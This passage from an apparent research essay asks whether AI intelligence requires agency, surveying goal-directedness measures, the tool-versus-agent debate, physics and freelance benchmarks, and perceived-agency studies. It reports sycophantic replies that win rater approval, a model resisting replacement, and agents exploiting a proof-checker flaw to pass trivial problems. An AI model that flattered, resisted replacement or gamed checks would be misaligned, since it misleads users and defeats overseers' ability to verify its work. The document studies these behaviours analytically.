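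Developers also reward replies that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts raters would score highly. A reply can win approval by being good, or by flattering or misleading the rater. Someone who shares a weak business plan may like to hear that it is brilliant. Bengio notes that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than the truth. Approval is probably the best candidate for a goal in an ordinary chat model, because it is an effect on the user and is relevant in every conversation.

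Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system may not adopt its training reward as its goal. If developers reward a robot for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is always green, the robot may instead learn to approach green things. Nobody will notice the difference until a maze contains something else green, such as a wall.

A model trained only to imitate text would be the clearest example of broad ability without goals. Current chat models have usually gone through later stages of training too, and some of their skill at hard problems comes from those stages, so we can't assume they gained that skill without also gaining goals. Even if they did gain goals, the goals may not have produced the skill. Training on checkable answers seems to add a lot of ability but very little preference about the world.

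### A simulator that plays characters

The goals may belong to characters that a model writes rather than to the model. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early version of this account and illustrated it with an artificial encyclopedia. Each article has a single, unnamed author. A third of these authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both, including any contradictions between them.

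Andreas generated 10,000 articles, trained a small language model on them and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an author who held one set of beliefs (A), 33% with an author who held another (B), and 36% only with an author who held both. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set that state to its average for A articles, the model produced statements from set A 89% of the time. The model as a whole had no coherent set of beliefs, but it could be consistent within an article by imitating one author.

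He argued that models trained on real text sometimes infer an author's beliefs and goals in the same way. He describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it any star ratings. One unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was good or bad. Fixing that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote a favourable or an unfavourable review.

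Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar view of chat models in 2023. Ward cites their warning that describing AI systems in human terms can mislead us when the systems resemble people only on the surface. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the current version of the account in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a user is talking to a character in a story that the AI generates rather than to the AI itself.

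Some of a language model's apparent goals may belong to a character it is writing. A model that resists replacement, for example, may be writing a character who is afraid to die. But the distinction between model and character matters less once the character can act. A novelist who invents a murderer is harmless because nobody carries out the murderer's plans, whereas a scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools, does carry out the commands of the Assistant, the character the model plays. If the same character also appears in nearly every conversation, its stable preferences are hard to tell apart from the model's. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether there are any sources of agency outside the Assistant.

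The simulator account gives some support to the view that intelligence doesn't require agency. In Andreas's experiment, a single network contained the information needed to imitate every type of author, and its internal state determined which one it imitated. If chat models are similar, most of the knowledge belongs to the simulator and the goals belong to whichever character it is writing. It seems that a simulator can't write a brilliant strategist without working out brilliant strategies, but this shows only that it can select actions for a goal, not that it has a lasting preference for any goal.

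### The intentional stance and Keshet's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to talk about a system's goals without first settling what is inside it. He called this the "intentional stance", which means describing something in terms of beliefs and goals, and he argued that it is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do. For example, most people would find it easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to save its queen than by reading its code.

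Ward uses this idea to define agency in AI. He says a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, or equivalently, that it adapts robustly to achieve coherent goals across a range of general environments. He finds the evidence about language models mixed. Reinforcement learning arguably makes their behaviour more coherent, but irrelevant features of a prompt can change what they do, which is evidence against their pursuing goals robustly.

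In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) objects that the intentional stance only explains how people predict a system. He compares a person who sees a dog in a yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The thought means something to the person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. The thermometer's reading is about temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs, like the thermometer's reading, are about things only because people interpret them that way.

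Keshet argues that the random draw usually used to pick each token of a reply isn't a choice by the system. If the draw gives "yes" instead of "no", the system hasn't weighed the alternatives or committed itself to the result. He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select the most consistent answer, because they don't recognise any of the alternatives as reasons.

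Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but the random draw of a token is the least important part of the process. Even if a program always took the most probable token, one could still ask why training had made that token the most probable. If it did so because similar outputs led to finished tasks, training has selected the output for its effects. Keshet describes training as predicting existing text, without any sampling. This omits reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust the weights according to what the model's own samples achieved.

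Keshet's main conclusion is that language models aren't morally responsible for what they produce, because responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own. He points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking promises in another, without treating either claim as binding. This is a good reason not to blame the model, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals, since a wolf hunting a deer has a goal and presumably makes no commitments.

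### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Psychologists have a way to distinguish goals from habits in animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. Researchers move the water, and if the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it had the goal of reaching water. A rat acting out of habit would keep going there.

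*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents in general as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, but it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice should head left.

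A thermostat fails this test. Suppose it turns on a heater when the room is below 20°C, and someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room. At 18°C the thermostat turns the machine on and keeps it running as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt to the new effect of its action, so it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the cooling machine, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

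They also consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour. They say the finished policy usually isn't an agent, because it no longer changes.

Language models complicate this verdict because they can adapt within a conversation even though their weights stay fixed. If an agent system's instructions explain that the "save" and "delete" commands have swapped meanings, a good model will probably use "delete" to save a file. The model passes the test, but its goal of saving the file came from the prompt. To find a goal learned in training, researchers would have to change the effects of a behavior that no prompt requests. For example, they could tell a model that a particular user distrusts praise. If the model stopped flattering this user, its flattery would look like a means to approval. If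 it continued, the flattery would look more like a habit. But a model that stopped might be imitating a person who wants approval.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the intentional stance into a number. They measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the score is

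average of ln p(action) − ln(1 / number of options)

where p is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to the action the system takes. The prediction doesn't assume perfect competence. For each level of success that a system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then use the level that predicts best.

Suppose a mouse has two options and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is unlikely to fail so consistently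 by accident.

The score can be read as evidence that the behaviour isn't random. The first mouse's scores over ten independent choices would add up to about 1.9, which typically means its behaviour is about seven times as likely under the goal-based prediction as under random guessing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. First, several goals can fit the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Second, the score depends on how researchers model the situation. With two mice, each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation can quickly become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

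This is a good reason not to treat a score as a measure of how much of a goal a system has. But experiments can rule out many rival goals, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread. The same approach could work for language models. "Help the user" and "win the user's approval" predict the same reply in most conversations, so researchers would have to study conversations where the user doesn't want to hear the truth.

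### Do models use all the ability they have?

A system may also fail at a goal because it lacks the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

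Testing a model on each part of a task separately gives an estimate of how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring blocks would let it average 17 cm, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random divided by the gain it was capable of, or 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures blocks poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

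Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest two-block tower. Each measurement of a block is noisy, but the model can measure as often as it likes.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** also build the two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the work.
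- **Combined:** do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

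The models ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. There is also some evidence that it can vary independently of ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. This evidence comes from one kind of task and from models that are now old.

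These tests only measure how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measurement. A low score might therefore reflect a goal from training rather than a lack of goals.

### Looking for a goal inside the model

Since different goals can produce the same behaviour, some researchers look for goals inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes criteria and intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals. A river reaches the sea without storing it as a target, but a thermostat stores a target temperature in its dial setting, and turning the dial changes the temperature to which the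 room returns. By this criterion, a language model has a stored goal if changing the relevant information inside it redirects its behaviour in a similar way.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

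The model also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short and one had a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Fetching a useless key looks more like a habit, such as the rat's return to a dry corner, than the pursuit of a goal.

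The researchers then trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best ones identified roughly 70–75% of the squares correctly and placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, so many of its mistakes seem to reflect an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. After the model had reasoned about its first move, a classifier predicted that move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

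A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues also edited the model's internal activity to represent the goal or the model on a different square. This affected the model's choice of move only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link between the map and the behaviour as unproven. In any case, the goal was in the prompt, so the experiment is about how a model represents an assigned goal.

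In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) treat agency as separate from intelligence and propose controlling it from inside the model. They describe three dimensions of agency: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues goals despite obstacles. "Agency sliders" would raise or lower each of these by adjusting the model's internal activity, though nobody has yet shown that they work. If they did, researchers could lower a model's persistence and see whether it became worse at answering hard questions, which would be a fairly direct test of whether its intelligence depends on agency.

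### Does the answer depend on the frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can show whether a system has agency in itself. They start from four conditions, based largely on earlier work by Barandiaran and others: an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Someone who applies any of these conditions first has to make a choice that the system doesn't settle. For a chat model, the choices might look like this:

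| Condition | What one has to choose | Two options for a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | The weights alone, or the weights with the scaffold and saved notes |
| Source of action | Which causes to include | Only the user's message, or also the model's internal computation |
| Goals | Which goals count as meaningful | Any goal that fits, or only one that improves predictions |
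| Adaptation | Which changes count | A different reply to a different message, or only a change in the weights |

The condition about goals shows the problem most clearly. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. One can also trivially explain any behaviour by supposing that the system values all outcomes equally, which makes everything it does optimal. Behaviour alone can't rule out this explanation, so one needs a further principle, such as Dennett's, to decide which goals are worth attributing.

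If Abel and colleagues are right, whether a chat model has goals depends on the frame of reference, just as a train passenger is still relative to the seat but moving relative to the ground. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that people could choose frames by how well they predict or explain. That seems reasonable, and once people agree on a frame, whether the model has goals is a factual question.

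Because whether something counts as an agent depends on where its boundary is drawn, people can easily argue about agency while describing different systems. To test whether a system needs agency to be intelligent, one has to look for both within the same boundary. Finding an agent in the whole training process doesn't show that the trained model needs agency, just as a thermostat can regulate a room without being an agent, though its designers are agents. Fixed weights answering a single question may show a great deal of ability and hardly any pursuit of goals, while a system that includes a scaffold and a week's work shows plenty of both.

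Abel and colleagues don't say whether intelligence requires agency, but they note that the answer may affect whether intelligence is also frame-dependent. If agency were part of intelligence, whether a program is intelligent could depend on whether an observer counts changes in its output as adaptation. Legg and Hutter might accept this kind of dependence, since their intelligence scores already depend on the choice of reference machine. Anyone who thinks a program either understands algebra or doesn't, whoever the observer is, has a reason to keep agency out of the definition of intelligence.

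## How much ability do goals, memory and tools add?

A language model with a goal, memory and tools can usually get more done than the same model answering one question at a time, but it is less clear how much of the gain is extra intelligence. Years before language models could work as agents, people were already arguing about whether an AI that only gave advice could match one that acted.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

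In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that advanced AI could be a tool that works out what to do and tells people, without doing it. Karnofsky was then a head of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the risks of AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

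In his scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data available. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the action. On this view, agency adds no intelligence, because all the thinking happens in the calculation.

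This works well for planning a route but less well for repairing a program. In the online shop, the second fault appeared only after somebody fixed the first, so a tool would have to recalculate each time a person reported a result. The tool would need no more intelligence than an agent, but the person would spend much more time.

The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both at getting things done and at thinking. The first claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, then

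overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If people take up half the time a job requires, a machine that becomes ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast machine could at most double the speed. As machines improve, companies gain more by removing people from the job.

Gwern's second claim, which matters more for intelligence, is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data, computations and actions. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at what temperature an alloy cracks, somewhere between 1 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample cracks at one temperature. If the laboratory can use each result to choose the next temperature, it can halve the range every time and find the answer in ten tests. If it had to choose all the temperatures in advance, it would need almost 1,000 tests.

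Karnofsky had already answered a version of this point by arguing that a tool can report which data would be useful and people can then collect them, as with the experiments a Scientist AI would propose. In the alloy example, the tool would give a temperature, a technician would run the test, and ten tests would still be enough. This answer is weaker for choices that a program makes thousands of times a second, since nobody could approve each one.

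Gwern counts many such choices as a kind of agency, including which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. But current chat models already focus on some parts of their input more than others, through a mechanism called attention. If this is agency, every chat model has some, and few people would deny that it helps. Like the Explainer's choice of hypotheses in the Scientist AI, attention needn't involve any preference about the world.

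Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, as a tool does. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also applies only to the best possible systems, and an actual agent may use its tools when it would do better without them.

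In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) offered another alternative to the single general agent. He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each with a bounded task, including some that develop new services. A translation service, for instance, turns one text into another and then stops. It could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry without needing to plan beyond the text it is translating.

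Drexler's services could include agents built for particular tasks, such as driving, so he wasn't arguing against agents in general. He claimed that a general agent that kept transforming itself would provide nothing valuable that a full range of services couldn't. The translation example is a good reply to the claim that broad knowledge must bring broad goals. He also expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems. That has turned out somewhat differently, since one model can now translate, write code and do physics. But people still mostly use it for one bounded task at a time, much as he described.

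### Why companies build agents anyway

Agents may be more commercially successful than tools that are just as intelligent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that there will be strong incentives to build capable systems that make and carry out plans. Such systems are useful because many of the tasks people want done involve planning and acting over time. The available techniques may also favour such systems, and planning may arise as a by-product of making a system more sophisticated.

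Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for abilities such as learning, deducing, remembering and planning, and explicitly excludes achieving objectives. His argument from usefulness is therefore about what people will build, and it would still hold if a system that only gave advice were as intelligent as one that acted.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its developers want that. The second claim is more relevant to intelligence, because it would mean that some degree of agency comes with ability at hard problems.

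A tool might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. An honest tool with no wish to act could still give this advice, and its owner would have to decide whether to reject the most effective plan available.

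Genewein and colleagues think that superhuman performance may not strictly require agency, but that the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous agents because human supervision is slow and expensive. Both can be true, because a company might replace an AI adviser and its human operator with an agent that was slightly worse at the job if the agent was much cheaper. The commercial success of agents is therefore poor evidence that agency makes them more intelligent.

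### The same model with more and fewer tools

Better evidence comes from changing a model's tools while keeping the model the same. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. One problem is to find a property of a black hole in four dimensions. A published paper treats a similar case in five, and the solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them and interpret the result.

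Each agent attempted the problems both with and without web search, and could write and run programs in both cases.

| Model | Scaffold | Solved with web and programs | Solved with programs only | Tokens processed with web (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 | 211 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 | 607 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 | 1,026 |
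| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 | 972 |

Web access made little difference. The five agents together gave 177 correct answers with it and 174 without it. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so chance could explain such a small gap. Many of the problems depend on formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which would explain why they rarely needed to look anything up.

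The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both ran in Codex with the same tools, but Astra solved 49 problems and DeepSeek solved 27. Opus and GLM both ran in Claude Code and solved 46 and 21. DeepSeek also processed about 27 times as many tokens as Astra, so extra work in the loop didn't make up for a weaker model.

Web access sometimes caused agents to make mistakes. Opus took the starting values for one problem from a related paper instead of using the ones the problem specified, and it didn't make this mistake without the web. Gemini and GLM used formulas from the paper on five-dimensional black holes without adapting them to four dimensions. These cases don't refute Gwern's proof, but they show that its assumption matters, since these agents had not fully learned when their tools could mislead them.

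The agents could run programs in both conditions, so neither shows what a plain chat model could do. Some of the problems would be practically impossible without running programs. One requires simulating fluid flow over a flat plate, which takes far more arithmetic than a model could write out. A program is essential for this arithmetic, but it contributes little understanding, because the model still has to choose the equations and interpret the result.

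*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing models by themselves. Some of its problems change an assumption in published physics, and the model has to work out what would follow. Without tools, the best of five models solved 74% of these problems and the worst 19%. Four of the five solved more of them with tools, but there were still conceptual errors and missing arguments.

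Zhang and colleagues also used their method of generating problems to produce training data, which raised a smaller model's accuracy on a separate science test from 61% to 72%. The improvement came from changing the model's weights rather than adding new parts around it, so the model became better at science without becoming more of an agent.

### Physics problems and freelance projects

GPT-6 Astra does much worse at paid work than at physics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported newer scores in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

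GPT-6 Astra worked as an agent in both the physics test, where it scored 98%, and the freelance work test, where it scored 21%. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't separate intelligence from agency, and it can't show the effect of adding agency to a model. It does show that an agent can be excellent at one kind of task and fail at most tasks of another kind.

A physics problem in the test is well defined and has a numerical answer that a program can check, whereas a freelance client wants a finished product, and people judge whether it is good enough. The client may also leave some requirements unstated, so the agent has to work out what would count as success.

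A small weakness is also more likely to cause a failure in a long project. Suppose a project has 30 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent will complete 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of such projects. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it will complete 40%. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows how an agent that is only slightly better at each step could finish nearly twice as many projects.

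A loop can have the same effect without improving the model's first attempts. If the first agent checked its work and corrected half of its mistakes, it would finish with 97.5% of the steps right and complete 47% of the projects. Checking is one of the main things a loop makes possible, but the older models that built block towers in tests by Everitt and colleagues often didn't check their work.

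Models and scaffolds both changed during the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so the rise doesn't show which of them caused it. Removing the tools wouldn't show this either. If the client wants an edited video, a model that can only write text will fail however well it understands film. To learn whether the added parts improve the model's judgement, researchers could ask it to plan the edit, or to criticise somebody else's, with and without those parts.

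### Who deserves the credit for the proofs?

AI agents also solved several famous mathematics problems in 2026. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and the "dying percolation conjecture", which is about grids whose links are each open at random. An infinite connected cluster appears when the density of open links is above a certain threshold. The conjecture is that no such cluster exists exactly at the threshold.

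A model's reasoning, the components around it such as memory and tools, other agents and human direction may all have contributed to these results. Expert direction seems to have been the least essential in some cases, because people with no formal mathematical training prompted some of the agents that solved open problems. Even then, mathematicians had developed the concepts involved and had usually stated the problem.

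Choosing a problem may be harder for current agents than solving it. Chandra and colleagues report that agents asked for new physics problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They also find agents poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. These observations come from their own use of agents and conversations with colleagues, which is weaker evidence than their test scores, but they suggest that human direction still matters a lot when nobody has specified the goal.

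Software that checks proofs can add a great deal without making the model any better at mathematics. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof in one attempt. If it makes n independent attempts, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is 95% for 300 attempts. A user without a way to tell good proofs from bad ones would gain little from this, because almost all of the 300 would be wrong. With a reliable checker, the same model becomes a system that nearly always succeeds. But the checker can only reject bad proofs, so the good one still has to come from the model. If the model has no chance of finding it, more attempts won't help.

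Teams of agents can make these attempts in parallel, divide a problem into parts, and share what they find. Genewein and colleagues note that giving one current model more time to think soon stops helping much, while running more copies may continue to help. They consider it an open question which kinds of problems a large group can solve that its members can't. A proof that splits into many separate lemmas is a good candidate. One that depends on a single new idea seems less promising, although more copies would have more chances to come up with it.

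Groups can also get better at passing the check without getting better at mathematics, so gains from a loop are only as reliable as its check. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The number of conjectures the checker accepted would have exaggerated what this group could prove.

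To separate the contributions, researchers could test one model on the same conjectures by itself, with a proof checker, and as part of a team, using the same total computing each time. The finished proofs can't provide this comparison. They do show that the models generated correct mathematics that no person had managed to produce, since a checker or a loop doesn't generate mathematical ideas.

### Weather models and other pure predictors

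For some tasks, goals, memory and tools seem to add almost nothing. A machine-learning weather model learns from decades of records how the atmosphere changes over a few hours. It makes a longer forecast by feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. It has no goal in the world and no tools, and it needs no memory of yesterday's forecast. Yet forecasts from such models rival traditional ones based on simulating the physics.

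A standing goal would probably not improve such a model. Repeated attempts would help less than they do with proofs, because nobody can check a forecast until the weather arrives. Choosing new data is more promising. A model that could send aircraft into the most uncertain parts of a storm would probably predict the storm's path better, just as choosing the temperatures helps the laboratory with the alloy. But Karnofsky's answer applies here too, since the model could identify the most informative measurements and people could fly the aircraft.

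An agent could also make its forecasts come true by controlling the weather, much as the oracle in the earlier example caused bank runs, but it wouldn't understand the atmosphere any better. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't always show that agency has made a predictor more intelligent.

Weather models are too narrow to show that a generally intelligent system could do without agency. They have plentiful records to learn from and always do the same task. An AI agent doing freelance work often has to find out what the task is by opening the client's files or asking what the client meant, and tools and a loop are hardest to replace for this step.

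### Being more intelligent and getting more done

A student with a calculator can solve more problems, but loses the advantage without it. A student who spends a year doing experiments may solve more problems even after leaving the laboratory. We would normally say that only the second student had become better at the subject. We could test a language model the same way, by having it work as an agent for a week and then checking whether it answers hard questions better than before without the added goals, memory and tools.

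Tools, proof checkers and repeated attempts don't make a model with fixed weights more intelligent, because they help only while the model can use them. Saved notes are less clear, because the answer depends on whether they count as part of the system.

Training in a loop, by contrast, changes the weights, and it probably explains part of what current models can do without tools. Experiments that add or remove parts from a finished model can't measure this contribution. For example, they would show that GPT-6 Astra hardly needs the web to do physics, even if it could never have become so good at physics without acting during training. To measure the contribution, developers would have to train two models with similar data and computing power, and let only one of them act during training.

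People who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals can reasonably reject the comparison with the calculator. By that definition, a scaffold that doubled the number of projects a system completed could make the system more intelligent, even if the model inside it stayed the same.

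## Experiments on how perceived agency changes trust, fear and blame

Goals, memory and tools can make a model seem more intelligent as well as help it get more done. If people automatically take planning and initiative as signs of intelligence, their impression that agents are more intelligent than chat models is weak evidence that intelligence requires agency. Long before language models existed, psychologists began studying perceived agency, the agency people attribute to a system whether or not it has any.

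### How readily people see agency

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student described the film mostly in geometric terms but called the large triangle "he" near the end.

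Another 36 students were told to treat the cardboard shapes as people and say what each was like. Judging by how the shapes moved, thirteen called the small triangle clever, sly or something similar because it seemed to help shut the large one in the house, and three called the large triangle stupid for falling for the trick.

Conversation is another strong cue of agency. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* cites several studies in which infants inferred agency from the ability to converse. In one, 12- to 13-month-olds watched an adult talk to a furry brown box that beeped back. A chat model gives people this cue with every reply, although it has no task of its own between messages.

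Knowing how an AI system works doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing it as an agent. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a qualitative study of people who had configured their own AI companions, describes one participant who had set up the mechanism that sent observations to her companion. She knew that AI lacked consciousness but still experienced the companion as expressing itself. People who build companions may be unusually ready to see them this way.

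### Agency and experience

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey about the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, agency (planning and acting) and experience (having sensations and emotions). People placed the robot's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience near a dead person's, as Ladak, Wilks and colleagues report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025).

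"Agency" is broader here than in the rest of the debate, because it covers memory and thought as well as the pursuit of goals. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) calls almost the same dimension "intelligence" and includes planning, choosing and deciding in it, along with knowing and reasoning. A survey in which people attribute agency to a machine may therefore show only that they think the machine is clever.

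Other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions. Bertram Malle's model has three, which *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) lists as affective capacities, social and moral capacities, and capacities for interacting with reality. Some other three-dimensional models split agency into planning and other kinds of thinking, which would suit this report's question better.

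Ladak and colleagues also ran their own survey, in which 975 US adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things from short descriptions and pictures. Two questions measured agency by asking how far each could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control. On a scale from 0 to 100, an adult human scored 94 and a rock scored 4. Every AI system scored below an ant. The highest AI score was 39, for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy.

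Participants rated AgentGPT, described as able to carry out tasks autonomously, slightly higher on agency than ChatGPT, described as able to answer questions. The two didn't differ significantly in perceived experience. This comparison of an agent system with a chat model is useful, but the products also differed in name, picture and fame. AlphaZero also scored higher on agency than ChatGPT, although its description mentioned only board games, so strategic skill, as well as freedom to act, seems to raise perceived agency.

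### Early experiments with cars, robots and moral decisions

In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and varied how much agency the car seemed to have. Some people drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter told them what it was about to do. The rest had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris and a woman's recorded voice gave the explanations instead.

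The results use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time.

People reported more trust in the nameless self-driving car than in the ordinary one (d = 0.93), and more in Iris than in the nameless car (d = 0.48). But autonomy alone affected only reported trust. When another vehicle hit them, people's heart rates and startled reactions suggested no significant difference in trust between the ordinary car and the nameless one, while people with Iris stayed calmer.

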